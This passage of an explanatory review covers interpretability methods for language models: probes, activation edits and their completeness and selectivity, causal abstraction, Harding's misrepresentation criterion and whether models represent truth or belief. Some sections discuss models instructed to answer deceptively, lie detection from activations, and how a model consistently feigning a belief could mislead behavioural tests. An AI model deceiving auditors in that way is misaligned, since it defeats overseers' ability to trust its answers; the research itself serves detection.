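False negatives often occur because an edit misses some of the information. A linear erasure may leave the subject's number encoded nonlinearly, or a copy may survive at another word, as Lasri and colleagues' results at layer 8 of BERT suggested.

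A researcher can check for surviving information by training new probes of several types on the edited activations and by probing later layers. If the subject's grammatical number is missing just after the edit but readable two layers later, the model has recovered it from somewhere else. The researcher can then edit several positions or layers together, as Li and colleagues did with Othello-GPT.

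Later layers may also compensate for an edit. Makelov and colleagues cite McGrath and colleagues (2023) on language models in which normally inactive components take over when researchers disable another. GPT-2 has such backups for the task with the two names. An edit could therefore remove information the model was using and barely change the output.

A researcher can look for backups by comparing each later component's contribution with and without the edit. If a component contributes more after the edit, disabling it along with the edit shows whether it was masking the effect. The researcher can also try the same kind of edit in a case where the model is known to use the property. If the output doesn't change there either, a null result elsewhere is little evidence that the model doesn't use the property.

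### Measuring completeness and selectivity

Canby and colleagues precisely define completeness and selectivity, the two measures that Khorasani and colleagues later used. Canby and colleagues measure both with validation probes, which they train on different sentences from those used to train the probes that build the edit.

Let d be the total variation distance between two sets of probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. When an edit shifts a property to a new value,

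completeness = 1 − d(probabilities after the edit, 100% for the new value).

When an edit erases a property with k values, the goal is equal probabilities:

completeness = 1 − (k/(k − 1)) · d(probabilities after the edit, equal probabilities).

For a property that should stay the same,

selectivity = 1 − d(probabilities before, probabilities after)/m,

where m is the largest distance possible from the starting probabilities. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity.

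Suppose an edit is meant to make the subject plural, and a validation probe then assigns "plural" a probability of 90%, so completeness is 0.9. If the same edit lowers another probe's probability that the nearest noun is plural from 70% to 60%, the distance is 0.1 and m is 0.7, which makes selectivity 0.86 and reliability 0.88. An edit that does nothing has a selectivity of 1, but if the validation probe was certain of the old value, completeness and reliability are both 0.

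Canby and colleagues compared six methods on BERT, with the subject's number as the target and the nearest noun's as the property to preserve. They chose validation sentences in which the two were independent, so that neither probe could rely on the other property. These are the results at the gap in the last layer, with each method at its most reliable strength:

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
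|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, shifts the value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Gradient, shifts the value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Gradient, shifts the value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Gradient, shifts the value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Null-space projection | Linear, erases | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear, erases | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Ravfogel and colleagues used the AlterRep method to mark words as inside or outside a relative clause. RLACE erases the smallest set of directions needed to make a linear probe fail.

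No method did well on both completeness and selectivity. Strengthening an edit raised completeness at first, but eventually selectivity fell faster. Gradient edits through nonlinear probes were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number less linearly in its earlier layers.

Methods that shifted the value scored higher than methods that erased it, even though AlterRep and null-space projection used the same linear probes. The erased activations match no real sentence and are unlike anything the validation probes were trained on, which may explain the difference. Harding's ablate condition requires only that the probes become less certain, so an erasure with low completeness is still evidence that the model uses the information if it damages the output in the expected way. If the output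 doesn't change, the null result is hard to interpret because some of the information remains.

More reliable edits generally had a larger effect on BERT's choice of verb. At most edit strengths, AlterRep lowered BERT's accuracy from 98.6% to almost zero. But selectivity here covers only one rival property, whereas Harding's control condition covers all of them.

The ranking also differs between models. On similar Wikipedia sentences, Khorasani and colleagues measured a reliability of 0.77 for AlterRep on Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.42 for FGSM and 0.47 for PGD. On Pythia-70M, AlterRep fell to 0.49, while both gradient methods reached 0.61. Their own method scored highest, at 0.87 and 0.89, but reliability only measures how cleanly an edit changes a property. The method follows the gradient of the model's output, so it is a weak test of whether the model uses that property.

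### Matching almost any algorithm to a model

Distributed alignment search is a method within a wider approach called causal abstraction. A researcher proposes an algorithm that the model might follow, such as "work out the order of the two names, then pick a name by its position". The researcher then trains a map from the model's activations to new coordinates, some of which stand for the order of the names, swaps those coordinates between two inputs, converts the result back into activations and runs the rest of the model. The score is the share of swaps after which the model's output matches the one the algorithm would give.

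Usually the map is linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if it can be any invertible function, almost any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
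- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Intuitively, the result holds because activations identify their inputs, so a complicated enough map can look up what the algorithm would output after a swap and move the activation to a point that produces that answer. The map itself computes the algorithm, much as an expressive probe can perform the task it is meant to detect.

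Sutter and colleagues tested this on the task with the two names, using Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest models learned the task, but nonlinear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size, with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most complex map scored almost perfectly throughout training. A linear map's score rose roughly with the model's accuracy and approached 100% only at the end of training.

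This gives Harding's linearity constraint a second justification, besides the evidence that models often read information linearly. Without some limit on the map, success in causal abstraction means almost nothing. Dropping the constraint from Harding's own test would instead mean that hardly any edit passed, because her conditions must hold for every plausible probe, and a flexible enough probe could usually recover the original value from an edited activation.

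Maps need some limit on their complexity, but linearity may not be the right one. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that models encode some things nonlinearly. Their linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even linear maps may have learned part of the task. The researchers advise using linear maps when there is reason to expect a linear encoding, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity, though they know of no principled way to do this.

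Testing the learned map on new inputs offers some protection against wrong answers. When the training and test sentences used different names, the map did poorly on the test sentences. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that a researcher with limited data can learn one that works on new inputs.

### What the probe reads and what drives the output

Two studies from September 2026 compare what probes can detect with what changes a model's behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues used a linear probe for truth on Google's Gemma 2 9B Instruct. They told the model to answer deceptively and asked it whether factual statements were true or false. At layer 20, the probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

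A sparse autoencoder broke the activations into 16,384 features. These were ranked once by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's, and once by the gradient of the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False". The two rankings shared 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. That overlap is well above chance, but most of the features closest to the probe were not among those the output was most sensitive to.

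The researchers then removed 16 features at a time:

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by match with the probe and strength of activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest match with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the edits hadn't broken its ability to answer. The size of the edits doesn't explain the differences either. Removing the features closest to the probe took away 13.9% of the activation's length but changed half as many answers as removing the features high on both rankings, which took away 5.7%.

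The random control is weaker because it matches the number of features rather than the size of the edit. Most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given input, so removing 16 at random may change almost nothing.

Deleting the probe's entire direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the direction did affect the output. Deleting only the features selected for both their alignment with the probe and their activation had nearly the same effect. Close alignment with a probe does not by itself show that a feature matters, because its effect also depends on how active it is.

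It is also unclear whether the model was using these features to represent truth. In one test with 800 statements, it answered "True" to 710 before the edit. Removing the features high on both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. If the model had been using the truth of a statement to lie, losing the signal for "true" should have made it more likely to answer "True". The result fits at least as well with the features pushing the model towards "True" regardless of the statement.

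*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) compared probing with steering over the course of training in six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, using eight checkpoints of each model and four families of tasks. At the earliest checkpoint, step 1,000, probes could already read the target property in every model with an AUROC of at least 0.99. Xun then steered each model along the probe's direction and measured the change in the correct answer's score relative to its strongest competitor. As a control, Xun made random edits of equal size at the same place.

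In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effect of steering was within two standard deviations of the random edits' average, so it was not clearly different from theirs. Four of the other five effects were negative, and all four occurred within the first 2,000 steps. The only clear positive effect was in the 12-billion-parameter model at step 8,000, and it was gone by step 16,000. With 48 comparisons, one would expect about two results outside that range by chance.

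Early in training, the model may have made little use of the probe's direction. At the first checkpoint, the 12-billion-parameter model's own output had an AUROC of 0.524 for the correct answer, close to chance. Its activations had a typical size of only 0.038 along the probe's direction, so an edit of length 1 was about 26 times the typical size. The negative effects at early checkpoints could therefore come from the edits making the activations unnatural.

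By the end of training, that model's output had an AUROC of 0.909, and steering still had no clear effect. But the largest effect in any model was 0.016, and the measurement noise was about 0.029 in the 6.9-billion-parameter model and 0.033 in the 12-billion one, so an effect as large as any found in the smaller models could have gone unnoticed. Xun reports that stronger edits didn't help, which counts against the edits having been too weak. Still, each edit changed one direction at one place, so the models could have been using the same information in another form or at another position.

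## Whether the model can misrepresent the property

Harding's third criterion requires that an activation could in principle misrepresent the property. Philosophers require this of representations because a theory on which a state can never be wrong does not determine what the state is about.

### Why a representation must be able to be wrong

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue about research on model internals, gives a standard example of misrepresentation, in which someone looks out of a window at night and mistakes a cow for a horse. Suppose a brain state means whatever it carries information about. This person's state occurs both when there is a horse outside and when there is a cow outside at night, so it would mean "horse, or cow at night", and the person would have made no mistake. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) calls this Fodor's disjunction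 problem and holds that any theory of representation must deal with it.

Suppose a probe finds an activation pattern that occurs at plural subject nouns and also at a few singular ones in unusual sentences. Correlation alone can't show whether the pattern means "plural" and is occasionally wrong, or means "plural, or singular in an unusual sentence" and is always right.

A common solution appeals to functions. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why evolution preserved hearts, so pumping is the heart's function. A heart that stops pumping fails at its function. Similarly, a state whose function is to indicate horses fails when a cow sets it off. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, says that an advantage of such theories is that they can explain error. They are controversial because they make the content of an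 organism's present thoughts depend on its history.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea allows functions to come from learning as well as evolution, so language models can have them. His "task function" is a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. Harding treats a model's task as a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is. An activation misrepresents a property if it leads the later layers to process the input as though it had a label it doesn't have. This usually makes the output worse, and it counts as an error because the task includes a measure of good output.

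The activation may misrepresent the property because the earlier layers produced it incorrectly, or because they worked as usual on an input unlike those in training. Some philosophers would not call the second case misrepresentation.

### Wrong information, no information and right information

Misrepresenting a property is different from carrying no information about it. If a set of activations carries no information about grammatical number, a probe that guesses will be right about half the time, but none of the activations is wrong about number, because none indicates a number. If a probe is right on 95% of sentences but reads "plural" from the activation for "The man with the children", the activations as a whole carry information about number, and this one may have the wrong value.

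A model can also give a wrong output when its activations contain the right information. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) trained a network to restore missing suffixes in Basque. Even when the network predicted the wrong suffix, probes could often recover the grammatical information needed for the right one. The probes had two hidden layers and may have computed some of this information themselves. But if the information was already there in a form the network could use, the error came from later processing.

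### Harding's test

A correct intervention is a modify intervention whose target is the true label, so it must move every plausible probe's answer closer to that label and meet the control condition. If the true label is "noun" and an edit raises a probe's probability for "noun" from 10% to 80%, the divergence falls from 3.32 bits (−log₂ 0.1) to 0.32 bits.

The activation misrepresents the property if this edit improves the output in an expected way. Harding therefore recommends testing inputs that the model gets wrong.

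Take Harding's example of BERT wrongly rejecting "John danced waltzes across the room", supposedly because it took "waltzes" for a verb. To test this explanation, a researcher could:

1. Check that probes for part of speech read "verb" from the activation at "waltzes".
2. Shift the activation until every plausible probe gives "noun" a higher probability.
3. Check that probes for other properties, such as the part of speech of "danced", give nearly the same answers as before.
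4. Run the remaining layers and see whether BERT now gives "grammatical" a higher probability.

The researcher would repeat this at different layers and positions, since the mistake may be present in some activations and not in others.

A higher probability could also mean that the edit made BERT more likely to accept ungrammatical sentences in general. One check is to make the same edit in "John danced waltzes across room the", which has an unrelated error. BERT should still reject this sentence.

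The criterion requires only that error be possible, so one confirmed misrepresentation meets it. If a model makes no mistakes on a task, a researcher has no errors to correct but can still use a modify intervention to give an activation the wrong value. If the output then changes as though the input had that value, the activation can misrepresent the property.

### When the probe and the label disagree

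Suppose a probe reads "verb" where the label is "noun". The probe may have misread the activation, the model may have misrepresented the word, or the label may be wrong. These explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Other plausible probes | Output before the edit | Effect of shifting the activation towards the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe errs | Often read "noun" | Usually right | Little change |
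| The model misrepresents the word | Read "verb" | Usually wrong | Output improves |
| The label is wrong | Read "verb" | Usually right | Output gets worse |

For example, an annotator might mark "waltzes" as a noun in "John waltzes across the room". BERT accepts the sentence, and the probes correctly classify "waltzes" as a verb. Shifting the activation towards "noun" should make BERT more likely to reject the sentence.

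This test works only if the measure of output quality doesn't depend on the disputed label. If a researcher used BERT to label each word's part of speech and scored its output against the same faulty labels, the edit would seem to improve the output. A second annotator who sees neither the first label nor the probe's answer can help rule this out.

The results are also less clear-cut in practice. An edit may have no effect because the model has another copy of the information. The probes may also all be detecting the same correlate of the property rather than the property itself.

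### Why another sentence's activation can't settle it

An apparently simpler method is to copy in an activation from a sentence that BERT gets right. Suppose BERT accepts "John danced polkas across the room". The researcher replaces the activation at "waltzes" in the original sentence with the one at "polkas", and BERT now accepts the original sentence too.

This shows that the difference between the two activations matters, but not that it is a difference in part of speech. "Waltzes" and "polkas" are both nouns, so the labels give no reason to expect the swap to change anything. To explain the result, the researcher has to assume that BERT represented "polkas" as a noun and "waltzes" as a verb, which is the claim under test. BERT might instead have rejected the first sentence because "waltzes" is a rarer word.

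Harding puts the problem in terms of counterfactuals. The researcher wants to know what would have happened if BERT had represented "waltzes" correctly, but the swap shows what happens when BERT represents the word the way it represented something else.

### Correcting the number of the subject

*Under the Hood* comes close to Harding's test. In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues studied an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time and updates a running memory. They compared the accuracy of probes for grammatical number on sentences where the network preferred the right verb and sentences where it preferred the wrong one. For the second layer's memory, average accuracy was 91% on the first group and 65% on the second.

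They also tested sentences with an attractor, a noun of the opposite grammatical number, between the subject and verb. When the network went on to choose the wrong verb, probe accuracy fell below chance after the attractor. The researchers concluded that the network no longer held the subject's number, but with two labels, that should give an accuracy of about 50%. A lower score suggests that the activations held the wrong number, or that the probes were reading the attractor's number instead of the subject's.

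The gap between the two groups appeared at the subject, before the network had reached the attractor. The researchers therefore stopped the network just after the subject, used gradient edits to move its activations slightly towards the true number, and let it continue. They tested this on 41 sentences and on 369 nonsense variants, which keep the grammar but replace words at random:

| Test sentences | Right verb preferred, no edit | Right verb preferred, with edit |
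|---|---|---|
| 41 originals | 78.1% | 85.4% |
| 369 nonsense variants | 70.7% | 75.6% |

These are net gains of 3 and 18 sentences.

Given "An official estimate issued in 2003", the network at first scored "suggest" slightly higher than "suggests". The edit reversed this, mainly by lowering the score for "suggest". The scores for "in" and "2003" hardly changed. The edit also made little difference to how well the network predicted ordinary text, so it probably didn't cause much general disruption.

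The result is good evidence that the network uses the probed information, but weaker evidence that it had misrepresented the subject's number. The true number determines the correct verb in this task, so when the subject is singular, pushing an activation towards "singular" should favour the correct verb even if the activation already indicated "singular" and the error arose elsewhere. A stronger test would compare sentences where the probe gave the wrong number with sentences where it gave the right number but the network still chose the wrong verb. The study reports neither this comparison nor the effect of a random edit of equal size.

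### Correcting inferences about what characters believe

In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) tried to correct language models' mistakes about other people's beliefs. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. In one version Noor sees the swap, and in the other she doesn't, so she still believes the pitcher holds oat milk. The model has to choose which milk Noor believes is in the pitcher.

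The researchers first trained linear probes to classify statements about Noor's belief as true or false from her point of view. Accuracy reached about 80% on Llama 2 13B and about 60% on Pythia 12B. When they randomly shuffled the labels as a control, accuracy fell to chance. That result was almost guaranteed on new stories, and it doesn't rule out the possibility that the original probes detected something merely correlated with Noor's belief.

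They then used contrastive activation addition, a form of steering. They averaged the difference in activations between positive and negative completions of the same stories, and added a multiple of this average while the model processed its answer. These are the accuracies before and after steering, in percent:

| Model | Noor sees the swap | Noor doesn't see it | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
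| Llama 2 7B | 44 → 66 | 44 → 71 | 44 → 54 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 84 → 97 | 56 → 94 | 47 → 91 |
| Llama 2 70B | 90 → 99 | 87 → 97 | 78 → 95 |
| Pythia 12B | 44 → 54 | 44 → 64 | 44 → 54 |

Some of the smaller gains may have little to do with beliefs. Llama 2 7B and three Pythia models scored exactly 44% on all three tasks in the study, for each version of the stories and for the two combined. They may have been choosing the same answer letter every time. If so, steering could have raised their scores by changing which letters they chose. This can't explain the rise from 47% to 91% for Llama 2 13B Chat. Steering vectors from this task also helped that model infer a character's belief from an action, raising its score on both versions from 31% to 87%.

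Even so, Harding's test requires a different intervention, one that shifts each activation towards the true label for its own story. Bortoletto and colleagues added the same vector for every story. A vector that only meant "Noor believes it is almond milk" should help in one version and hurt in the other, but for Llama 2 13B Chat, the same vector at the same strength helped in both. The vector may have made the model better at taking Noor's perspective, as the researchers suggest, or at answering this kind of question, without correcting a wrong value for her belief.

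Steering along directions found by probes had a much smaller effect, raising the same model's score on both versions from 47% to 59%. The researchers also chose the layer and steering strength separately for different results, and they don't report steering with random vectors.

They tested control stories in which the swap is replaced by an irrelevant event, such as a musician starting to play. Steering seemed to help here as well. But for all 12 models, the control scores, both before and after steering, exactly match those for the stories in which Noor sees the swap. This may be a reporting error, so the control adds little evidence.

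### Whose standard of correctness?

The right answer is less clear when a model continues a false text. Suppose a flat-earther's forum post begins "As everyone here knows, the Earth is". A model trained to predict text should give "flat" a high probability. The dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* raises the objection that such a model isn't misrepresenting anything "by its own lights", because it is predicting the next word well. People who call the sentence false are applying their own standard.

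*Are language models rational?* (2024) makes a similar argument about belief. It holds that a language model's internal states are good or bad depending on how well they help it model its training data, so their correctness is tied to the text and not directly to the world the text describes. On this view, a model may represent the world because doing so is an efficient way to predict text, but that alone does not make the representations beliefs.

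Harding's test can't resolve this without a choice of task. Suppose an edit that shifts the model towards the truth lowers the probability of "flat" from 80% to 10%. The edit improves the output if the task is to tell the truth, but makes it worse if the task is to predict the writer's next word and that word is "flat", because the prediction loss rises from 0.32 bits to 3.32.

Harding accepts this consequence. She stipulates the task and defines representation relative to it. This seldom causes trouble for grammatical properties, because a model that misrepresents whether a subject is singular or plural will usually also predict the next verb badly.

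Herrmann and Levinstein argue that the objection confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. Evolution favoured humans who left more descendants, yet humans track the truth about many things because doing so was useful. A model might similarly track the truth because that helps it predict text. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explicitly connects this idea to functions, proposing that a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the training loss.

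On this view, a part of the model can have its own standard of correctness, just as a heart's function is to pump blood and not to leave descendants. One part might track the shape of the Earth and another what the writer believes. If the writer believes the Earth is flat and the model predicts "flat", both parts can be accurate. The second part would misrepresent the writer if it marked them as an astronomer and the model predicted "round". So continuing a false text is not evidence of misrepresentation, but it doesn't show that misrepresentation is impossible.

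According to a reader's comment on the dialogue, taking a cow for a horse is a mistake if it leads to bad predictions, for instance about what a torch will reveal. This standard doesn't depend on history. Harding's test is similar in that it depends on how an activation affects later output.

*What does it mean to represent?* (2022) discusses a stricter requirement from the philosopher Mark Bickhard, who holds that a system must be able to evaluate its own representations, as when someone who mistakes a rope for a snake later discovers the mistake. A history of training or evolution doesn't give a system this ability, because that history lies outside the system. Harding's criterion doesn't include this requirement, so a model could misrepresent a property in her sense without ever being able to detect the error.

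### Pretraining, later training or the prompt

If correctness depends on a task, something has to fix what the task is. There are at least three candidates, and they give different verdicts on the forum post:

| What fixes the task | What counts as a good output | Is "flat" an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on text | The word that comes next | No |
| Later training to give truthful answers | A true statement | Yes |
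| A prompt asking for the post in the writer's voice | A plausible continuation | No |
| A prompt asking for a corrected version | A true statement | Yes |

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how the internal states of a system that learns only from text could be about the world. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) explains that, on their account, a state must have a function that involves the world to be about it. Pretraining may not give a state such a function, because predicting missing words concerns relations between words. Later training may do so. They suggest that a prompt containing a task and a worked example can also set a standard beyond predicting the next word.

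Later training doesn't guarantee that the standard is truth. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that the activations of pretrained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that later training redirects them towards the beliefs people express in texts and annotations. If the people rating a model's answers share a misconception, training rewards the model for repeating it.

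The prompt is a harder case because Shea's task functions need a history of selection or learning, and a prompt may be entirely new. Harding considers it unclear whether learning from a prompt counts as a stabilising process. One possible answer is that training stabilised a general ability to follow instructions, and the prompt only specifies which instructions to follow. Even then, a researcher should state the task before running the test, because almost any change in the output could count as an improvement on some task.

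### Is the criterion redundant for truth?

Herrmann and Levinstein consider the misrepresentation criterion redundant for their purposes. They argue that a model with a representation of truth could misrepresent a claim by assigning it the wrong truth value. Testing whether the model uses the representation already involves switching truth values to see what happens.

Testing whether the model uses an activation can also show that the activation can misrepresent the property, provided the test switches the encoded value. Suppose an edit marks "Paris is in France" as false, and the model then answers as though Paris were somewhere else. The activation can evidently be wrong while the rest of the model still uses it. Erasing the truth value would not show this, because the model's answers might only become less certain.

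But the argument depends on the assumption that the state represents truth, which is often the point in dispute. Suppose a model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a truth probe classifies its activation for that claim as "true". The state is wrong if it represents truth, but right if it represents what most people believe and most people do believe this. To test which it represents, a researcher could shift the activation towards "false" and ask the model both what the capital is and what most people think it is. Only the first answer should change if the state represents truth, whereas both should change if it represents common opinion.

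Herrmann and Levinstein start with questions on which a model should have true beliefs, and leave detecting systematically false beliefs for later. They say that a model should generally perform better when its beliefs change from false to true, and Harding's correct intervention tests something close to this. But in their examples, they make a true belief false and look for worse answers. Many kinds of damage can make an answer worse, whereas an edit is much less likely to fix a particular mistake by accident without changing the model's other answers. Successful corrections would therefore be valuable evidence even if the criterion itself is redundant.

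## Which criteria carry over to truth and belief

People usually work out what someone believes from what they say and do, without examining the brain. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that this works badly for language models, and that researchers should look for beliefs in the models' activations instead.

### Why look inside the model

Decision theorists have standard ways of eliciting beliefs. To learn whether someone thinks P is more likely than Q, they offer a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true. To measure a degree of belief, they ask for a probability x and pay 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² if it is false. This payment is based on the Brier score, a "strictly proper" scoring rule, which means people maximise their expected payment by reporting what they really think. Someone who is 70% confident can expect 79 cents for answering 70%,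 75 cents for answering 90%, and 70 cents for answering 100%.

A language model can't receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. Asking the model directly isn't reliable either. In an earlier paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann point out that models confidently produce falsehoods. Training teaches a model to give a suitable answer to "Do you believe this?", which it could do without consulting any internal record of its beliefs. Anything in the prompt may also affect its answer.

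Researchers can read and change every activation in a model, then run it again from exactly the same starting point. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false (or with some level of confidence) and helps to determine the output. They accept that many theories of belief don't require one, but they look inside models because they thought in 2024 that models' behaviour offered too little evidence.

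That part of the case has since become weaker. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case, including requests for probabilities, decisions and bets at stated odds. They then tried to explain all the answers to a case with a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's supposed degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

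logit(probability of "yes") = a + b · logit(z),

where logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)). The constants a and b can differ between questions, but z stays the same. For the most capable models, a z inferred from some of the answers ranked the remaining answers correctly in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons. Weaker models were much less predictable.

So bets can reveal something about a capable model, even though nobody pays it. But z only summarises how the model answers. If a model consistently pretended to believe something across all 16 questions, z would reflect the pretence, so an auditor who suspects deception still has a reason to examine the model's internals.

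### Why a text predictor might track truth

Some critics doubt that language models have any internal representation of truth for a probe to find. Levinstein and Herrmann quote Emily Bender and colleagues, who called language models "stochastic parrots", and Murray Shanahan, who argued that a bare language model only models which words are likely to follow which. The reply described earlier is that tracking the truth may help a model predict text.

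*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gives an example of how distinguishing true statements from false ones could help a model predict text. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a text is fairly likely to explain that this is an old misconception. After "The Earth orbits the sun", it is more likely to go on to discuss the other planets.

Levinstein and Herrmann consider it largely an empirical question whether training a language model produces accurate beliefs, or any beliefs at all. They cite work in philosophy and biology on conditions in which selection doesn't favour accurate beliefs, or doesn't favour having beliefs.

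Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show one way a model could come to encode truth linearly. They propose that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat.

The evidence comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the events were false, but two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. This support is only indirect, because the labels show whether the article presents an event as having happened. For example, if an article correctly reports that a plane did not crash, the crash is labelled false even though the report is true.

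They then built a toy world in which each training sequence has two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct; otherwise, both are random.

Suppose a network has memorised all the facts but can't tell which kind of sequence it is reading. Its best guess is to give the correct second attribute a probability of about ρ. If it can tell from the first attribute, it can be certain in true sequences and spread its probability widely in false ones. When there are very many possible attributes, this lowers its average loss on the second attribute by

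H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

The saving is 1 bit if half the sequences are true and 0.08 bits if 99% are.

The network detects falsehood by comparing what it reads with what it remembers. For a subject, it adds the remembered attribute and subtracts the subject. For an attribute, it adds the subject that the attribute belongs to and subtracts the attribute. If all the terms have equal weight, the results are:

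| Sequence begins | Contribution of the subject | Contribution of the attribute | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France, Paris | Paris − France | France − Paris | 0 |
| Capital of France, Rome | Paris − France | Italy − Rome | Paris − France + Italy − Rome |

After a false statement, four terms are left over, so the activation is longer than after a true one. Layer normalisation then rescales every activation to the same length. Some parts of the activation, such as the part that marks the position in the sequence, are the same whether the statement is true or false. Suppose this constant part and each of the four terms have length 1. After rescaling, the constant part has length 1 if the statement is true and 1/√5, or about 0.45, if it is false. A linear probe can detect this difference. The rescaling also makes the network more confident about the second attribute after a true statement.

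When Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer network with ρ at 0.99, it memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. Truth became linearly readable only after about 7,500 batches, around when the network learned to be less confident in false sequences. Small transformers trained on factual English sentences also memorised the facts before truth became linearly readable.

Llama 3 8B gave the correct answer about 4.6 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. Adding the difference between the average "true" and "false" activations at layer 11 tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences.

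In the toy world, however, the "true" attribute is the one that occurs most often with its subject in training. If Sydney appeared as the capital of Australia in most of the training text, the same mechanism would mark "Sydney" as true. The experiment shows that predicting text can produce something like a truth direction, but the direction could equally represent what people usually write.

### The four standards and Harding's criteria

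Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards for a belief-like representation correspond to Harding's criteria as follows:

| Standard | What it requires | Harding's counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded beliefs are reasonably accurate on questions where the model should have true beliefs. | Information |
| Coherence | The decoded beliefs are consistent and don't change when a sentence is rephrased. The decoding also works for logical combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". | None |
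| Uniformity | The representation is consistent across subject areas, and the same way of decoding it works in all of them. | None |
| Use | The model tends to use the representation, in a role appropriate for belief, to determine its output. | Use |

They leave out misrepresentation, which they consider redundant for truth.

Coherence has no counterpart for grammar because grammatical number is a property of words, and words can't contradict or imply one another as claims can. Uniformity, the requirement that one decoder work for every case, seems less specific to belief than has been suggested. Lasri and colleagues found that BERT encodes grammatical number in different directions for nouns and verbs, so the requirement is relevant to grammar too.

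An accurate probe shows that a model's activations carry information about whether statements are true, but the probe's outputs may not match the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about whether a stock will rise or fall. The uncle's predictions carry perfect information about the stock, since the forecaster can always be right by reversing them. But the resulting forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs, and the uncle will buy stocks according to his own predictions. A probe trained on labelled statements is like the forecaster, because training selects whatever reading of the activations best matches the labels. Training also sets the probe's probabilities to reduce the probe's own loss, so the model need not be 90% confident when the probe outputs 90%.

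The use standard is meant to rule out such cases, but it is harder to test for belief than for grammar. Changing the subject's number should change the verb, but the effect of changing a belief depends on what the model is doing. An accurate belief is useful both for informing someone and for deceiving them, but the model would say opposite things in the two cases.

Yetman thinks the use standard should specify more precisely what role the state plays and what behaviour it supports. Yetman also suggests that accuracy, coherence and uniformity may be reasonable conditions on belief without being conditions on representation in general. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), for example, applies the four standards to language models' representations of emotions and finds that accuracy has no direct equivalent, because there is no fact for such a representation to be correct about.

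### Theories of belief and the needs of the interpreter

Herrmann and Levinstein want the standards to fit philosophical accounts of belief and to be useful to people studying models. These two aims don't support the standards equally.

The use criterion comes most directly from theories of belief, since both everyday psychology and decision theory treat beliefs as states that guide action. The coherence criterion also has a strong basis in theory. Decision theorists usually define degrees of belief over a whole system of claims, including their negations and combinations, and require them to obey the laws of probability. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that isolated "beliefs" that don't fit together wouldn't be beliefs. Coherence also has a practical purpose, since a probe isn't very useful if its reading changes with the wording of a sentence.

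Uniformity is a practical requirement. A model might track the truth about cities differently from the truth about numbers, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would in some sense have beliefs. But researchers couldn't use a probe trained on cities and numbers to find out what the model believes about a subject where they don't know the answer. A probe would be most valuable for subjects like that.

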